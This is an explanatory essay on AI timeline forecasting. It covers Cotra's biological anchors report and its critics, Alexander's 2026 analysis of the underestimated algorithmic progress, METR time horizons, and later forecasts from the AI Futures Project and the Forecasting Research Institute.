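The genome anchor is based on the size of the human genome, which is only about 750 million bytes. Evolution searched among these compact instructions for building a brain rather than among all possible brains, and perhaps engineers could do the same. Cotra was sceptical because a mouse's genome is about as large as a human's. She calculated that, if the anchor were right, it would have cost about $2.25 million in 2020 to train a mouse-sized network that could learn a new video game within an hour or so. Companies could easily afford that, but nobody had such a network.

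The evolution anchor depends largely on estimates for nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms that includes *C. elegans*. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes are alive at any moment. If each performs about 10,000 FLOP/s, together they perform roughly 10^25 FLOP/s, about as much as all human brains combined. Cotra assumed that our ancestors were on average about as simple and numerous as nematodes, and multiplied 10^25 FLOP/s by the roughly 10^16 seconds since neurons appeared.

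She thought it about 90% likely that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough, partly because AI had already learned to recognise objects with far less computing than evolution had used. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that repeating evolution would also require simulating the environment in which animals evolved, while the 10^41 covers only their nervous systems. The omission matters if one treats the anchor as a ceiling, but it has little effect on the median date because 80% of the weight is on anchors with smaller figures.

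### From operations to a year

To find when these amounts would become affordable, Cotra projected three trends from 2025. She assumed that the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would start at $1 billion and double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. Better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years. On these assumptions, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, would double about every nine months.

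At her prices, $1 billion would buy about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. The medium-horizon figure is 75 million times larger, a gap of 26 doublings. At nine months per doubling, closing it would take about 20 years, until 2045. The median for her whole forecast was later because the limit on spending would begin to slow growth in the early 2040s, and because she put more than a third of her weight on larger amounts of computation.

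Cotra's result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, another forum post, also gives her medians of 2090 under conservative assumptions and 2040 under aggressive ones. In August 2022 she moved her own median to 2040 and put the chance by 2030 at about 15%.

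### Whether a brain says anything about an AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in his December 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) He argued that how much computing an AI needs depends on how the AI works, not on the amount of computing in a brain, a lifetime or the history of life, and that nobody knew how the first transformative system would work.

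Yudkowsky saw Cotra's report as the latest in a series of similar attempts. Moravec had calculated the computing power needed to run a brain and ignored training. Cotra included training, but Yudkowsky saw no reason to think that this new quantity was the one that mattered. He also cited "Platt's Law", a joke that forecasters always put AI 30 years ahead. Cotra's 2050 fits it exactly, but the joke is weak evidence against her forecast because many of the best-known earlier dates do not fit. In 1958 Good put AI 20 years away, and in 1976 Moravec put it ten years away.

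Yudkowsky's challenge about the game of go is a more serious objection. If better algorithms only halve the computing needed every two to three years, ten years of progress would cut it by a factor of roughly 10 to 30. AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading professional in 2016, should then have been possible in 2006 with about that many times more computing power. Yudkowsky invited his opponents to reach a professional level at go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power but only the methods known in 2006. Researchers were then just beginning to find ways to train networks with many layers, and a moderately larger computer does not make up for a missing method.

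Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, defended the report in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with sceptics that people would almost certainly not build transformative AI in the way the calculation assumes, and that computing power was probably not the only obstacle. But he valued the calculation for the limits it set on timelines. On Cotra's figures, by 2060 companies could afford almost any training run that anyone had thought necessary, and researchers would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He therefore put the chance of transformative AI at about 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100.

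This is a good reply to people who thought AI was centuries away. It is less effective against Yudkowsky, who expected AI sooner than Cotra did, because plentiful computing in 2060 does not make an earlier date unlikely. Karnofsky thought the chance of AI by 2036 was at least 10%, but had little sympathy for anyone who put it above 50%, as several prominent forecasters did by 2026.

Others defended the calculation as a framework that people could fill with their own numbers. In a comment on Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), one reader compared it to a climate model and pointed out that someone who considers data the bottleneck can enter figures that reflect this. But this flexibility also means that the framework does not settle much by itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recalled replacing Cotra's values with ones he found more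 plausible and getting a median of about 2030.

### The rate that was wrong

By early 2026, a median in the 2050s looked too late to most people who had taken the report seriously. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), published on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander tried to find the mistake in the forecast. He relied on John Crox's 2025 review of a model by Tom Davidson, who in 2023 had extended Cotra's calculation by letting AI speed up AI research. That change moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox compared the growth rates that Cotra and Davidson had assumed with Epoch AI's measurements.

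| Growth per year | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

(The 2.8 is the expected total divided by the expected gain from algorithms. That 3.6 appears twice is a coincidence.)

Cotra and Davidson forecast spending and the price of computing fairly accurately, but they did not include companies letting training runs last longer. Algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7 on a logarithmic scale.

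The effect on the date is large. GPT-3 took roughly 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and twelve orders of magnitude more is 10^35, a little above the medium-horizon figure. The time needed is 12 divided by the logarithm of the annual growth:

12 ÷ log10(3.6) = 12 ÷ 0.556 = 21.6 years

12 ÷ log10(10.7) = 12 ÷ 1.029 = 11.7 years

Counting from 2020, the dates are about 2042 and 2032. Cotra's own median was later than 2042 because she expected growth to slow after 2025. When Crox put the observed rates into Davidson's model, its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

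The choice of anchor matters less when growth is faster. Moving from the medium to the long horizon adds 3.5 orders of magnitude, which takes more than six years at the expected growth rate but only about three and a half at the observed rate. Alexander found that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor hardly changes the forecast, since the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. The older hardware forecasts also depended more on the doubling time than on the brain estimate.

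Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of programs that label photographs. Between 2012 and 2019, the training compute needed to match AlexNet, the Toronto network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, fell 44-fold, or by half every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not test their ideas on it directly. But halving every 16 months is a gain of only 1.7 times a year, so her caution explains less than a third of the error, and most of the error came from relying on data about photo-labeling programs. According to Alexander, later research found that algorithms improve much faster on difficult tasks, where researchers have not used up the easy gains.

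Other readers had questioned the forecast for algorithms before the results were known. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model, despite its many parts, depended on one or two trends, mainly Moore's law, and remarked in passing that its forecast for algorithms deserved little trust. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, correctly expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also objected to her use of fixed growth rates. If she had used ranges, as she did for the anchors, the forecast would have put the chance of transformative AI by 2030 at more than 8%.

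Alexander concluded that the report was sound apart from one badly wrong parameter. His evidence is limited, because transformative AI had not arrived. The corrected model gives 2030, but this shows only that it agrees with other forecasts made in the mid-2020s, and those forecasters had seen the same rapid progress.

The observed growth rate allows a partial test of the anchors. If training compute has grown 10.7 times a year since GPT-3, it reaches 10^28 FLOP in 2025 and about 10^29 in 2026, measured as the compute that 2020 methods would need. AI has therefore passed the adjusted lifetime figure without causing an industrial revolution, which counts slightly against that anchor. At the same pace, it would reach the short-horizon figure in about 2028 and the medium-horizon figure in about 2031.

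### The reply on LessWrong

Later in February 2026, a critic replying to Alexander on LessWrong, the forum where Cotra had published her draft, argued that the real problem was an irrelevant input rather than one wrong parameter. Multiplying rough guesses can work well when each is within a factor of two or so, because some errors cancel, but the product is meaningless if one of the guesses has nothing to do with the answer. The critic thought the evolution anchor showed this had happened, because the number of nematodes has no bearing on how hard it is to build an AI. In the critic's view, a method that produces such a figure and gives it 10% of the weight should make readers doubt the other anchors too.

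Averaging several anchors does not remove this difficulty. An average is useful when the estimates measure the same thing with independent errors. Cotra's anchors are rival theories about how much computing training requires, and if they are all wrong in the same way, so is the average. She gave a 10% probability to none of them being right, but assumed that training would then need more computing. Her model could account for an unexpected method that needed far less only as faster progress in algorithms, the part she had studied least.

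The critic also thought such a change had already happened. From 2024, AI companies increasingly had their models work through a problem at length before answering. This is called test-time computing because the extra computing happens when someone uses the model, not when the company trains it. By published estimates, GPT-5 took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train in 2025, at most three times as much as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about 100 times as much as the one before.

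Its abilities grew much more than that. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. By METR's January 2026 figures, this horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, a roughly 60-fold increase that training compute alone cannot explain.

Alexander had acknowledged the change but considered it too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. A commenter on the reply similarly argued that test-time computing had brought about two years of progress almost for free, but that it becomes expensive with further use and can soon cost more than hiring a person.

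The two sides disagree partly about how to classify test-time computing. If it counts as a better algorithm, it belongs in the growth rate that Cotra underestimated, and correcting that rate fixes the model. If it counts as a new way of building AI, Yudkowsky was right that something outside the model would make transformative AI arrive sooner. Either way, he was right about the direction of the error, although the systems that showed this came from scaling up the kind of neural network Cotra had in mind. The critic's doubts about the anchors are harder to answer, because nobody will know how much computing was necessary until a transformative system exists.

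Cotra's horizon is the length of the examples a system learns from, while METR's is the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. Alexander's argument in the Astral Codex Ten review, that METR's results rule out the anchor based on seconds because models can already do tasks that take hours and are still not AGI, therefore does not quite work. Language models learn largely by predicting the next word, and companies then train them further on longer problems. The models' ability to finish tasks of several hours suggests, if anything, that short examples teach more than Cotra's medium and long anchors assume.

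### What AI could do in 2026

The longest time horizon METR had reported by October 2026 was "at least 16 hours", for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it had too few tasks of that length. In its January figures, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

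Programming had changed most. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company adopted in May, up from a few percent in early 2025. Cotra had expected networks trained on short examples to do this kind of work. According to the Chinese technology site QbitAI, the best score on the hardest level of the FrontierMath mathematics test rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, on a corrected set of problems.

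Open-ended research was harder. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully still needed human intervention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI systems the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The systems did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

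AI's wider economic effect was still far from Cotra's standard for transformative AI, which was to raise the world economy's growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. In a McKinsey survey of August 2026, only 37% of companies reported any effect from AI on their earnings, the same share as a year earlier.

### Forecasts without a brain estimate

The AI Futures Project still projects effective compute, but it no longer uses the brain to decide how much is enough. Its forecasters, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, look at what AI systems can already do and estimate when they will reach a stated level of ability. Their main milestone is the "automated coder", an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

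They first tied this milestone to METR's time horizons, but they had difficulty deciding which horizon an automated coder would have and were unsure whether any finite length was right. In their mid-2026 update they added two other measures, the revenue of the leading AI company and the speed-up that AI gives programmers. They prefer the speed-up because its target is clearer.

Kokotajlo's simple version of the calculation has the same form as a hardware date. He estimates that AI makes programmers at AI companies twice as productive and that an automated coder would correspond to a factor of 20. The quantity he expects to grow steadily is the gain, the speed-up minus one, which he thinks doubles every five months:

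5 months × log2(19 ÷ 1) = 21 months

Twenty-one months from the middle of 2026 is the spring of 2028. The starting speed-up is uncertain. METR measured between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study it thought was biased downwards, while Anthropic's employees estimated theirs at about 4 in an internal survey. Starting from 1.04 gives a date in early 2030, and starting from 4 gives one in the second half of 2027. As with the brain estimates, even a 75-fold disagreement about the gain (the speed-up minus one) moves the date by less than three years. If the gain doubled every ten months instead of every five, the wait would be three and a half years.

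The group's revenue method extends the past relationship between the leading company's sales and the abilities of its models. Sales can also grow for other reasons, such as devoting more computers to customers, so the forecasters have to adjust for this. Kokotajlo found it somewhat reassuring that time horizons, speed-up and revenue led him to nearly the same date. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the group admitted that its members might have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

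The group also compares actual progress with *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in 2025, and estimates that progress has been 70 to 90% as fast as the scenario described. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Halstead is more cautious and gives a 60% chance that it arrives by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. All these forecasts assume that only technical difficulty slows the work, so they would be too early if companies or governments paused it.

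The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, reports much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the forecasters. Multiplying the experts' two figures gives a chance of roughly 40% by 2050, although multiplying medians is only approximate.

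Different definitions explain some of the difference. The institute's AGI has to outperform 90% of professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical, while an automated coder only has to program. The institute also asked what will happen, including any delays from regulation, while the AI Futures group asked how fast development could go.

Different definitions do not explain the whole gap between the forecasts. Halstead thinks it unlikely that more than five years would pass between an automated coder and an AI that matches top experts at nearly all intellectual work. Adding five years to Kokotajlo's 2028 gives 2033, still 17 years before the expert panel's median. In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032, close to the 2033 date.

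Forecasters still disagree, mainly about how quickly success at programming will spread to other work. The AI Futures group expects automated coders to speed up the research that produces better AI. People who expect slower progress can point to the rejected research results and the flat company earnings. The Forecasting Research Institute has cautioned that its median expert is probably too pessimistic about AI progress, judging by recent benchmark scores.
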